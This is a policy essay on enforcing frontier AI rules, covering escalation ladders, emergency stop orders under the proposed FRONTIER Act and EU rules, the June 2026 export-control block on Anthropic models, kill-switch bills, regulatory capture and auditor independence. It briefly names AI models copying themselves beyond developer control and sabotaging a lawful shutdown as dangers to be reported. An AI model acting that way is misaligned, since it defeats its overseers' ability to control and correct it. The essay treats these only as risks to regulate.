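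### A starting rung for each kind of breach

When a developer breaks a rule, the regulator can choose the starting rung based on how serious the risk is and whether the developer reported the breach promptly, reported it late or concealed it. The numbers in brackets refer to the eight-rung ladder above, and the deadlines are illustrative.

| Risk | Conduct | Starting rung | Deadline for the fix | Condition for stepping down |
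|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Minor**, such as an outdated safety framework | Prompt | Private finding (1) | 60 days | An examiner confirms the fix |
| | Late | Daily fine for the delay (4) | 30 days | The same, and the next two reports arrive on time |
| | Concealed | Revenue-linked fine (5) | 30 days | The same, and a year of record checks finds nothing else hidden |
| **Serious but reversible**, such as weak testing of a model the developer hosts itself | Prompt | Outside tests (3) | 30 days | The evaluator is satisfied |
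| | Late | Outside tests and a daily fine (4) | 14 days | The same, and the next two reports arrive on time |
| | Concealed | Outside monitor (6) and a revenue-linked fine | 14 days | The monitor reports a clean year |
| **Possibly irreversible**, such as poor protection of a dangerous model's weights | Prompt | Freeze on new uses of that model (7), no fine | 3 days | An outside evaluator confirms the fix |
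| | Late | Freeze on all new releases and internal uses (7), and a revenue-linked fine | 3 days | The same, and the developer has corrected the cause of the delay |
| | Concealed | Restriction of the model (8), a revenue-linked fine and a monitor | 1 day | Down to a freeze after the fix; the monitor stays for at least a year |

Suppose a developer discovers that hundreds of contractors could have copied the weights of a model with dangerous cyber abilities. If it tells the regulator the next day, it can't put the model to new uses until an outsider has checked the security fix. If it waits a month to report the problem, it must stop all launches and pay a fine. If it says nothing and an examiner finds out, customers may lose access to the model as well.

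The gap between these outcomes has to be large enough that a company does better by reporting a breach than by concealing it. Suppose a prompt report leads to a three-week freeze on a product that would earn €1 billion a month, which costs the company about €0.7 billion. If the regulator discovers one concealed breach in five, as in the earlier example, concealment has to cost more than €3.5 billion when discovered. That is almost three times the maximum EU fine for a company with €40 billion in turnover, so the rest would have to come from other sanctions, such as a freeze of well over two months.

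### Whether to start high

The main argument for starting with a freeze is that a warning letter leaves the danger in place while the developer responds. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a thief copies the poorly protected weights during those three weeks, and that the theft would cause €100 billion of damage. The expected damage is €1 billion, more than the €0.7 billion cost of the freeze. With the same damage and cost, the freeze is worthwhile whenever the chance of theft is above 0.7%.

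Freezes at these odds would be unpopular. At a 1% chance, 99 in 100 would prevent nothing, and the developer, its customers and probably some politicians would point this out each time. If a regulator loses too many of these arguments, it may be stripped of the power to impose freezes.

A high starting rung can also slow the regulator down. The Federal Reserve's staff hesitated over a mild memorandum because they thought they needed more evidence, and they would presumably have wanted more still before stopping the bank's business. Developers may also report less if an honest report can halt a launch. The phrase "possibly irreversible" is also flexible enough that an ambitious regulator could apply it to almost anything an AI company does.

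The regulator should still start high for a short list of dangers that the law names in advance, such as theft or publication of a dangerous model's weights, a model copying itself beyond the developer's control, or a model giving practical help with a biological weapon. The first freeze should cover only the affected model, lapse after 30 days unless the regulator shows that the problem remains, and carry no fine if the developer reported promptly. For everything else, the regulator can start low and rely on deadlines. If the danger is immediate but nobody has yet established a breach, the regulator needs the separate emergency power.

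### Coming back down

Regulators write less about moving down the ladder than up it, although tit for tat depends on moving down too. Under prompt corrective action, a bank that rebuilds its capital returns to a better category. However, a parent company that guarantees the bank's recovery plan stays liable until the bank has been adequately capitalised, on average, in each of four consecutive quarters.

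At Boar's Head, FSIS relied first on paperwork and later on observation. Its condition for lifting the suspension was "adequate written corrective and preventive measures", according to Food Poisoning Bulletin. A written plan is weak evidence from a plant that had corrected one violation after another without solving the underlying problem. When the company arranged to reopen the plant, Food Safety Magazine reported that federal inspectors would replace state inspectors and monitor it more closely for 90 days.

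An AI regulator could separate these steps in the same way but demand better evidence for the first. The freeze or restriction would end as soon as an outside evaluator confirmed the repair, since keeping it longer would only punish customers. Closer inspection would continue until the developer had shown that the repair lasted. Ninety days is a long time in a meat plant, which makes food every day, but a developer might not train or release anything important in that period. It would be better to continue the closer inspection through the developer's next two major models than for a fixed number of days.

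Stepping down shouldn't make it harder to step up again. Officials delayed downgrading Silicon Valley Bank partly because colleagues had recently called it satisfactory, so the rules should bar officials from discounting new evidence because of a recent good rating. If the same breach recurs within three years, the regulator should start one rung higher than before. The developer's tier stays the same throughout, since it depends on the hazard.

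## Stopping a model in an emergency

An environmental health officer in England who finds rats in a restaurant kitchen can serve a notice that closes the business immediately, without a prior warning, if there is an imminent risk to health. The council then has three days to ask a magistrates' court to confirm the closure. If it misses the deadline, or the court decides there was no imminent risk when the officer served the notice, the council has to compensate the owner.

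The officer acts first, but must soon afterwards prove the case to someone independent. Emergency powers over AI models vary widely in how soon the government must do this.

### Food powers that the FDA rarely uses

Until 2011 the FDA could ask a company to recall contaminated food but could order a recall only for infant formula. The Food Safety Modernization Act gave it two emergency powers that year. The FDA can now order a recall if a food will probably cause serious illness or death and the company has refused to recall it. It can also suspend a food plant's registration, which bars the plant from selling food in the United States. In both cases the company can get a hearing within about two days.

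The FDA has rarely used its powers to order a recall or suspend a facility's registration, while food companies carry out hundreds of voluntary recalls a year. It started the mandatory recall process twice in 2013, over dog treats and a dietary supplement, and both companies gave in. It issued its first recall order in April 2018, when a company selling the herbal product kratom refused to withdraw batches contaminated with salmonella. The FDA first suspended a registration in November 2012, at the Sunland peanut butter plant in New Mexico. Sunland had begun recalling its products two months earlier, so the suspension mainly kept the plant from restarting.

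Companies may recall food voluntarily because they know the FDA can force them to, in which case the power works even when the FDA doesn't use it. But an agency reluctant to confront companies would also rarely use the power. In 2017 the health department's inspector general criticised the FDA over recalls that had taken weeks or months to begin, which suggests at least some reluctance.

Rare use also means nobody gets much practice. The FDA went seven years before issuing a recall order, in an industry with tens of thousands of plants. An AI regulator overseeing ten developers might go much longer, and its first order would probably come during the worst emergency it had faced. The regulator should rehearse once a year with each top-tier developer by ordering the company to restrict a test system and timing the response.

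### The EU's interim measures and the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The European Commission can order interim measures against a developer before opening formal proceedings, under procedural rules it adopted in July 2026. The proposed FRONTIER Act would give the US Secretary of Commerce a similar power.

| | EU interim measures | FRONTIER Act emergency orders |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | An urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects | An "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident |
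| **Proof** | A first-look finding that the developer has broken the Act | A preliminary determination at first, then a written finding with facts and reasons; no breach needed |
| **Duration** | The rule sets no limit | 45 days, then 90 days, renewable on a new finding |
| **Review** | The EU's courts | A hearing at the Commerce Department, then a federal court |
| **Internal use** | Doubtful | Covered, as is development |

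The EU's requirement of a breach could be awkward. Suppose a developer has tested its model carefully and filed every report, and then a stranger discovers a trick that makes the model write working attacks on water systems. The Commission would have to accuse the developer of breaking the law before it could act. It could probably find grounds, since the Act gives developers a broad duty to reduce systemic risks. But a company that has just called the regulator for help will cooperate much less if the regulator responds with an accusation. The American design is better here because it requires only that the model be dangerous.

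The missing time limit is a more serious flaw. In EU competition law, interim measures must run for a stated period. The Commission is unlikely to use its power over AI models recklessly, since it imposed no interim measures in competition cases between 2001 and 2019. But a developer would still have no date by which the Commission had to justify keeping its model off the market. The Commission could fix this itself by putting an expiry date in each order.

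The FRONTIER Act is much more detailed. According to the bill's text from the U.S. House of Representatives, an emergency would run roughly like this:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and gives the developer a chance to fix the problem. If there isn't time, the Secretary explains why in writing and offers the chance afterwards.
2. The provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it.
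3. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide, and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
4. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that is earlier. The Secretary can replace it with a final order before then.
5. The final order lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding on the facts at that time.

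The Secretary can't issue another provisional order on the same facts, so the order lapses if the department acts too slowly. Each order must also state what would end it, and the Secretary has 14 days to answer a request to lift it. The EU should copy most of these rules.

The review gives the developer limited protection. The Secretary who issues the order also decides the hearing or picks the officer who conducts it. Except for constitutional claims, no court can review a provisional order until a final order replaces it. A developer whose product earns $1 billion a month could therefore lose $1.5 billion before a judge looked at the evidence. For the restaurant owner, by contrast, an application goes to court within three days. A federal court in Washington, D.C., then reviews the Secretary's final order and can overturn it only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

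A court with access to classified evidence could review a provisional order within about a week, while the order stays in force. The bill keeps judges out for six weeks, presumably because its drafters feared that a judge who didn't understand the technology would switch a dangerous model back on. That could happen, but a better safeguard would be to make the judge defer to the department on technical questions.

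The word "imminent" is also a weaker limit than it appears. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of the harms in the table. Read literally, the definition requires the risk to exist now, but the disaster could be years away. A determined Secretary could apply that definition to most very capable models.

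In another respect, the trigger is too narrow. Suppose criminals use a model to attack 100 companies separately, and each attack does $50 million of damage and injures nobody. The total is $5 billion, but no single incident comes close to $1 billion, so the Secretary couldn't act unless something larger also seemed likely.

The order can cover the whole model or only certain users, purposes or channels, and it can allow a use on condition that particular safeguards are in place. Unless the Secretary says otherwise, it also applies to modified versions of the model and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. Without this rule, a developer could avoid the order by making a small change to the weights and renaming the model.

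A developer that defied an order could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day. A product that earns $1 billion a month brings in about $33 million a day, so a single daily fine wouldn't stop a company from ignoring the order. The bill's other penalties matter more. A court must order compliance if the developer has violated the order or is about to, and anyone who wilfully violates it could go to prison for up to ten years.

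For the largest developers, the outside verifier would also help start the process. The Office of Rep. Trahan explains that a verifier who finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary. That is a long time in an emergency, and a phone call on the first day would be better.

### The June 2026 export controls

The United States has already stopped a frontier model once, without any of these procedures. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order for voluntary testing of frontier models, which disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". On 10 June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reported.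 On 12 June the government blocked a model from Anthropic.

According to Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, the Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter to stop the Mythos and Fable models, on the ground that researchers had found a way around their safeguards. Such a letter tells one company that it needs a licence to export a particular item.

*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) explains that the letter prohibited Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use Fable 5, which in practice meant ending public access altogether. The letter didn't explicitly order a shutdown, but a service with a huge number of users can't easily check everyone's citizenship.

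Bullock, a lawyer who works on AI safety and wants stronger federal regulation, leaves open whether the decision was wise, since people disagreed about how serious the flaw was. He objects instead that the government seemed surprised, improvised with powers that were not designed for AI and may not have been lawful, and gave the company no due process. He calls the result a de facto licensing regime.

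The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. The think tank, a longstanding critic of the administration, accepts that another government might legitimately have done the same, but it worries more about favouritism. The Defense Department was already fighting Anthropic in court, and an administration with secret criteria could hold back one company's model while approving a rival's.

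The think tank also bases the licensing label on how OpenAI then released GPT-5.6. On 26 June, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told the government who they were. The administration approved a broad release on 8 July. No law required OpenAI to wait those 12 days, but it had just seen what could happen to a company that displeased the government.

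The controls on Anthropic didn't last, since the company was offering the public a newer Fable model by November, but published accounts don't explain what it had to do to get them lifted. Other developers would find this very useful to know, because a company that can't tell what would end an order can only guess at how to avoid one. The administration finished a framework for testing new models in August but kept it secret, and in mid-October Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered.

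Commerce had no better option than the June order. Congress had passed no law for this situation, and waiting for one would have been absurd when the flaw might have been grave. That is why the lack of intermediate powers matters so much. People could get around the safeguards on a model with dangerous cyber abilities. A regulator with a full set of powers could have blocked the riskiest cyber requests, limited them to vetted security teams, or given Anthropic three days to repair the safeguards and an outside evaluator to check the repair. Most people who used Fable to write emails or fix spreadsheets wouldn't have noticed any of these measures.

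Commerce could control only exports, so it sorted users by nationality, which had little to do with the danger. An American criminal could use the same trick as a foreign one, and a hospital in Manchester that used the model to find its own security flaws posed no threat. The letter shut out all of them. It also gave developers a reason to keep quiet about any flaws they find.

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act seem to have recognized the need for an emergency power. Bullock's list of the main catastrophic-risk provisions in the earlier draft they circulated, the Great American AI Act, doesn't include one, but the version they introduced in July has a whole section on it. That section would also be the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

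This might not have prevented the June order. Officials could say that a flaw was serious but not catastrophic, or that their concern was foreign access, and use export law as before. The government would then have more freedom to act against smaller dangers than against larger ones. Congress could close this gap by applying the rule to any restriction based on what a model can do, with an exception for ordinary controls on exports to hostile countries.

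### How many false alarms to accept

A regulator that waits for proof of danger before stopping a model will sometimes act too late, but if it acts on every alarm, most of the models it stops will be harmless. How serious this tradeoff is depends on how long the stop lasts and how much of the model it covers.

Suppose a regulator gets 100 serious alarms, and two of them are real. Each real danger would cause $50 billion of damage if the model stayed in use, and each model earns $1 billion a month. The regulator could ignore all the alarms, or it could stop every model for 45 days. It could also stop every model for a week, test it, and extend the stop to 45 days only if the tests find a danger. Assume the tests catch 95% of the real dangers and wrongly flag 10% of the harmless models.

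| Policy | Lost revenue | Damage not prevented | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Never stop a model** | $0 | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| **Stop every model for 45 days** | $150 billion | $0 | $150 billion |
| **Stop for a week, then test** | $38 billion | $5 billion | $43 billion |

The last policy has by far the lowest total losses of the three, though its record would look terrible in a newspaper. About 12 of the 100 models stay off for the full 45 days, and only about one in six of those is dangerous.

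These numbers are invented and leave out a lot, notably the losses of customers who depend on the model. But they show why a short first order is worth having, as long as the regulator has testers ready to use the time. If finding testers takes a month, the regulator ends up with the second policy.

The result also depends heavily on the size of the disaster. If each real alarm meant $5 billion of damage instead of $50 billion, ignoring all of them would cost $10 billion and the week-long stops would cost about $39 billion. This supports keeping full stops for catastrophes. The FRONTIER Act's minimum of $1 billion is arguably too low for that. A week without this product costs about $230 million, so in purely financial terms the Secretary would need to believe that the chance of a $1 billion disaster was above 23%. A 45-day stop would cost more than the disaster. (Deaths are another matter,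 and the bill rightly counts them separately.)

A narrower order costs less, so a smaller chance of preventing harm can justify it. If blocking cyber requests from unvetted users costs 5% of the product's revenue, doing so for 45 days costs $75 million. With $50 billion at stake, the order is worth issuing even if the chance that it prevents the loss is only 0.15%. The bill allows such orders but doesn't expressly require the Secretary to prefer them. It should require the Secretary to explain in writing why a partial restriction wouldn't be enough.

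Food law's compensation for mistakes is harder to copy. A council can afford to pay a restaurant for three lost days, but a regulator that might owe $1.5 billion for one wrong order would probably never issue any. A fast hearing and a short expiry date on each order therefore protect the developer better.

The FRONTIER Act leaves the final decision to the Secretary, who must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but can overrule this more specialised official. Given the worries about favouritism in June, it would be sensible to publish any disagreement between them, with secrets removed, once the danger has passed.

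### What a stop order can't undo

An order works only if the developer can carry it out. The AI Kill Switch Act, a separate House bill from Representatives Lieu and Moran, would require large developers to have that ability. According to Lieu's office, the required capabilities include stopping a model's operations, cutting off users and shutting the model down completely. The emergency section of the FRONTIER Act has no such requirement.

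Under the Lieu and Moran bill, the Homeland Security Secretary would decide when to intervene, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence. Tom's Hardware reports that developers would have to report incidents including ten or more deaths, $100 million in economic damage, or a model sabotaging a lawful shutdown. The Next Web reports fines of up to $2 million a day for having no kill switch and $20 million a day for refusing to use it. The sponsors called Commerce's use of export law in June awkward.

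The two bills would work better together, but Congress should choose one department to be in charge. Otherwise, Homeland Security could order a developer to shut down a model while Commerce was still offering the developer a chance to fix the problem.

Even a perfect kill switch works only on copies that the developer controls. Once a developer has published a model's weights, no order can recall every copy the way a company recalls food, because anyone can make more copies for almost nothing. The FRONTIER Act's orders bind the developer, its affiliates, and people who knowingly act together with them. They don't cover someone who downloaded the weights and runs them independently. Even if they did, the government would first have to find that person, possibly in another country.

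Stopping a model also doesn't undo what it has already done. If it has explained to someone how to make a pathogen, or planted hidden access in a power company's network, turning it off leaves the knowledge and the access in place. Investigators may need the model, or at least its logs, to work out what it did. An emergency order should therefore require the developer to store the model and its records securely rather than delete them.

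The only useful time to stop a model whose weights will be published is before release. A law could require developers to give, say, 45 days' notice before publishing the weights of any model above a capability threshold, and let the regulator test the model during that time. The rule would annoy companies that release open models and do nothing about a foreign developer that ignores it, but the delay is small given that publication can't be reversed.

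### Where the federal bills stand

Congress has passed none of this. Representative Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July with five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

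Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a stronger measure but had not published a text. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported on 11 September that they were debating a duty for AI companies to design safe products, with a role for the federal courts. The draft would let the government block the release of certain unsafe models, and a company could challenge the decision in court, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The negotiators also considered letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026). That would be a useful intermediate step, since the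 government could ask for evidence before issuing an order.

The talks then stalled. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributed part of the difficulty to President Trump's opposition to regulation. At the end of September, Cruz said there was still no bipartisan agreement and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

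Democrats won both chambers in that election. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), WilmerHale expects more congressional oversight and advises AI companies to prepare for inquiries early in the new Congress. Congress can open an inquiry more easily than it can pass a law, and the president can still veto a bill. Bills that haven't passed expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and must be reintroduced. Until such a bill becomes law, a Commerce Secretary who wants to stop a dangerous model will have to rely on much the same export powers as in June.

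## Keeping supervisors and auditors independent

A supervisor with discretion over when to escalate can choose not to escalate at all. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite recognised that years of dealing with the same people and the freedom to overlook small breaches help a regulator and a firm cooperate, but also make it easier for the firm to win the regulator over. A frontier AI regulator would face an extreme form of this problem because it would supervise perhaps ten companies and have examiners working permanently inside the largest.

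### How an industry wins over its regulator

Companies influence their regulators most visibly through politics. They lobby for weaker laws, smaller agency budgets and friendlier appointments, and they pay for election campaigns. Leading the Future, a network of campaign groups whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reported raising $125 million in 2025 for the 2026 midterms. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, the assemblyman who sponsored New York's RAISE Act. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Even an honest official would know that a company under investigation could spend millions against the legislators who protect the agency's budget.

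Examiners can also lose their independence if they hope to work for the company one day. This matters more in AI than in most industries because developers employ most of the people who can judge a frontier model's tests.

A regulator also depends on the industry for information. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely when technology changes fast, companies know much more than officials, and a few firms hold most of the resources. AI meets all three conditions. Policymakers who recognise their own ignorance ask experts for advice, and those experts often work for the dominant companies.

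A shared outlook is the hardest threat to independence to detect. An examiner who spends every day with a developer's engineers may start to find their view of a risk reasonable, even if no one offers the examiner anything. Developers also wrote the first safety frameworks, and the laws now require more documents of the same kind. That was a sensible start, because developers had thought about these risks longer than most governments. But if developers leave a danger out of their frameworks, examiners may never think to look for it.

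Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), before any of the three American state laws existed. Fifteen experts mentioned agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence, 13 mentioned advocacy, and 10 mentioned influence over academics. They worried mainly that capture would lead to weak regulation or none. The interviews are good evidence of what informed people feared in 2024, but not of how often capture happened.

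### What counts as proof of capture

People often call a regulator captured when they dislike its decisions. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a much higher standard. They count it as capture only when the industry steers the rules, or the way officials apply them, deliberately and repeatedly. Anyone who alleges capture should do three things:

1. Explain what the public interest required, in terms specific enough that someone could prove the explanation wrong.
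2. Show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest.
3. Show that the industry intended this, and that its actions plausibly caused a good part of the change.

One of the oldest pieces of evidence for regulatory capture is an 1892 letter in which the railroad lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney argued that the commission's supervision was almost entirely nominal and that it would grow friendlier with age. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one interested observer predicted, not what the commission later did.

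California's SB 53 is harder to judge. Industry pressure probably explains some of the fivefold rise in its revenue threshold, but the higher threshold also spares smaller companies a burden. A critic would therefore have to say which developers the public needed the law to cover, and why. A single amendment also doesn't show a repeated pattern.

Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard will miss some real cases of capture. It is a good standard for accusing an agency, but a legislature shouldn't wait for that much proof before adding safeguards, because safeguards are meant to prevent capture.

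They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off if the government scrapped or completely replaced the regulation, from weak capture, where industry influence reduces the benefits but the regulation still does more good than harm. They suspect that weak capture is fairly common. If they are right, evidence that AI companies have influenced a regulator is usually a reason to repair it rather than abolish it.

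### Two supervisors, one bank

Regulatory leniency is hard to show because a favorable rating may simply mean that the firm is well run. American banking offers an unusually good test. Since the mid-1990s, state and federal supervisors have taken turns examining many state-chartered banks, generally every 12 or 18 months. The schedule is fixed in advance, so a bank's condition does not determine which supervisor examines it.

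*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared the ratings that federal and state supervisors gave the same banks between 1996 and 2010. Federal supervisors made 62% of all downgrades and 69% of downgrades to 3 or worse, on a scale from 1 (best) to 5. State supervisors made 55% of the upgrades, partly undoing the federal decisions. The gap was widest in the rating for management, which leaves the most room for judgement. An AI examiner would have at least as much room for judgement in rating a developer's safety culture.

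State supervisors' leniency seems to have done harm. Banks that federal supervisors had rated much more harshly than state supervisors had were more likely to fall into severe distress. A gap one standard deviation wider was associated with a 40% higher likelihood. Agarwal and colleagues are cautious about reading this as cause and effect, but they think the gap reflects delays in dealing with problems.

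In the study, the most important reason for state supervisors' leniency was concern for the local economy. When a state's unemployment was one standard deviation higher, the gap in leniency between its supervisors and federal ones grew by around 50%. States that spent less on training and had fewer experienced examiners were also more lenient.

The study found no evidence that the revolving door, the movement of staff between regulators and the firms they regulate, made examiners more lenient. States whose examiners more often moved into finance were stricter. This test is weaker than it looks, because the study also uses those moves as a sign of an examiner's ability. A state with talented examiners could have strict ratings and many departures even if a few examiners were doing favours for future employers.

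By Carpenter and Moss's standard, most of this isn't capture, because nobody has shown that the banks caused the leniency. But an official who goes easy on a bank to protect local jobs delays action just as much as one who hopes to work there. California's attorney general enforces the law against companies that employ thousands of Californians and pay a lot of tax. The FRONTIER Act would put the federal regulator in the Commerce Department, whose main job is to promote American business. A separate agency, or at least a fixed term for the Under Secretary for AI Security, would protect the regulator's independence better than a rule about gifts and shareholdings.

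The banking evidence is also a reason not to have a strict and a lenient regulator take turns. Ratings became more lenient after the two regulators switched from examining banks together to alternating. If several AI regulators share the work, they would do better to examine a developer jointly. A single regulator could have a second team rate some developers independently and investigate whenever the two ratings were far apart.

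### Examiners who leave for the industry

The strongest evidence that job prospects corrupt decisions comes from the US patent office. *Revolving Doors and Regulatory Capture* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that examiners there granted considerably more patents to the firms that later hired them.

Studies of finance suggest the opposite. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, used online CVs to follow the careers of more than 35,000 current and former bank regulators. More people left regulation when enforcement was intense. If banks rewarded leniency with jobs, one would expect fewer to leave at those times. Lucca and colleagues think it more likely that banks hire people who understand the rules, and that banks need more such people when enforcement is strict.

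*The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) found that financial firms became less risky in the quarter after they hired a former regulator. This is consistent with firms hiring regulators for their expertise, although it doesn't rule out that the regulators did the firms favours before being hired.

The results may differ because a patent examiner has a lot of control over an individual application, and so has something valuable to offer a future employer. Bank examiners, by contrast, work in teams, and other officials review their conclusions. This suggests that no examiner at an AI regulator should be able to close a serious finding alone.

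Hiring for expertise has its own drawback, because an official who plans to sell knowledge of the rules benefits when those rules are complicated.

A long ban on former employees joining the industry would deal with the conflict of interest, but it might leave the regulator without good staff. Among people who started in bank regulation in 1988, 88% were still there three years later, compared with 64% of those who started in 2008, according to Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight*. The best educated tended to leave soonest. An AI specialist would probably never join the regulator if it meant staying out of the industry for five years after leaving.

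A lighter rule could work better. An examiner would have to report any job talks with a developer and stop working on its case the same day. Colleagues would then recheck any findings about that developer that the examiner had closed in the past year. Examiners would also have to wait a year, on full pay if necessary, before joining a company they had supervised. Paying ten people $300,000 each to wait would cost $3 million, which is very little compared with the damage one suppressed finding could do.

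### Auditors that the company pays

Private auditors have a more direct conflict of interest than government examiners, because the company they check is often also their customer.

The Peanut Corporation of America sold peanut products that other companies put in their own food. It hired a private auditor, AIB, which in March 2008 gave the company's plant in Blakely, Georgia, a "superior" rating of 910 points out of 1,000. A second auditor gave the plant 91 out of 100 the next month, Food Engineering reports. A salmonella outbreak traced to the company's products then made at least 691 people ill, according to CIDRAP News' *Lawmakers grill food companies over use of tainted ingredients* (2009), and 6abc reported that officials blamed the outbreak for at least nine deaths.

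Nestlé had sent its own auditors to the company's plants in Blakely in 2002 and Texas in 2006. At Blakely they found rodent droppings, insects and no plan for dealing with hazards such as salmonella, and they saw similar problems in Texas. Nestlé refused to buy from the company. Representative Bart Stupak, who led the congressional inquiry, said the conclusions changed completely when the company wasn't paying the auditors.

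Payment may not be the whole explanation. Nestlé's visits took place years earlier, and AIB's basic audit cost about $1,000, compared with $20,000 to $30,000 for its most thorough one, according to Food Engineering's *There's plenty of blame to go around*. The two auditors in 2008 noted mould and a lack of leadership in quality assurance but still gave the plant excellent scores.

An auditor can also apply the wrong standard. CIDRAP News' *Auditor gave cantaloupe farm high marks before Listeria outbreak* (2012) describes a Colorado farm that received a "superior" rating a few weeks before its melons were linked to a deadly outbreak. The auditor had checked the farm against basic industry standards, not the FDA's safety guidance.

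Better evidence on payment comes from Gujarat, in a separate experiment from the one on extra inspections. The state requires its more polluting plants to submit an audit each year, and normally the plant hires and pays the auditor. Auditors and plants told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013) that an audit report could cost as little as $200 to $300. That was less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors presumably didn't take them.

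The experiment covered 473 plants. 3ie gives the number that moved to a new system, chosen at random, as 233. The new system had four parts:

1. A lottery assigned each plant its auditor.
2. The auditor received a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

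Under the old system, 29% of the readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. The new system reduced this by 80%, to about 6%. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly under the new one, so the state didn't have to find more honest auditors to get better reports.

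Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts together, so they can't say how much each contributed, though some non-experimental evidence suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped. A legislature that copied only the cheapest part would therefore have little reason to expect the same improvement. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

### Who would choose the AI auditors

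Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would choose and pay both the yearly auditor and the licensed verifier. The EU's rules for outside experts are closer to the Gujarat experiment.

| | Who chooses | Who pays | Main check on the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act auditor** | The developer | The developer | The developer must publish the report, with redactions |
| **FRONTIER Act verifier** | The developer, from licensed verifiers | The developer | The regulator can order another assessment or revoke the licence |
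| **EU outside expert** | The European Commission | The Commission | The Commission can end the appointment |
| **Gujarat experiment** | A lottery | A central pool | An independent agency repeats 20% of the readings |

The bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives bars the developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars tying the auditor's pay to the results. But the auditor checks the developer only against the developer's own framework, so a company with a weak framework could get a clean report, as the melon farm did.

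The licensed verifier has the more useful job of judging whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. It must show that it is independent of the AI industry and disclose where its money comes from. It sends each report to the regulator and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't ask for changes before the regulator sees it. The regulator must revoke the licence if models that the verifier approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This gives verifiers a good incentive to report problems. Congress's audit office would also report every year on how independent the verifiers were.

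Even so, the developer would choose the verifier, and the bill's verification rules wouldn't stop the developer from replacing a strict one when the contract ended. The verifier would also have broad immunity from lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only over deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. Some immunity is reasonable, since few organisations would take the job if one mistake could bankrupt them. But with immunity this broad, a careless verifier's main risk would be losing its licence.

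Gujarat's old system already included that threat. Auditors needed recertification every two years, couldn't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. They still misreported 29% of the readings. The threat was weak because nobody routinely checked their work. The FRONTIER Act would allow but not require the regulator to order repeat assessments.

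The European Commission chooses the experts who evaluate models on its behalf. To judge their independence, it must consider any ownership, staff or resources they share with AI developers, and any contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months. A developer can object to an expert it thinks isn't independent. These rules cover only the Commission's own evaluations. Developers find their own outside evaluators for routine testing under the EU's code of practice.

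Illinois requires annual independent audits from 2028. If developers choose their own auditors, they can look for lenient ones even when financial ties are banned. The state has more than a year to set up a better system, longer than the White House's SI Force has given developers to hire auditors.

A scheme for AI based on the Gujarat experiment could have developers pay into a pool according to their tier. A public lottery would assign each developer a licensed verifier for two years, excluding any that had recently worked for that developer. The verifier would get a fixed fee, and a second one would repeat a random fifth of the assessments. If ten assessments a year cost $5 million each, the repeats would add $10 million to a bill of $50 million.

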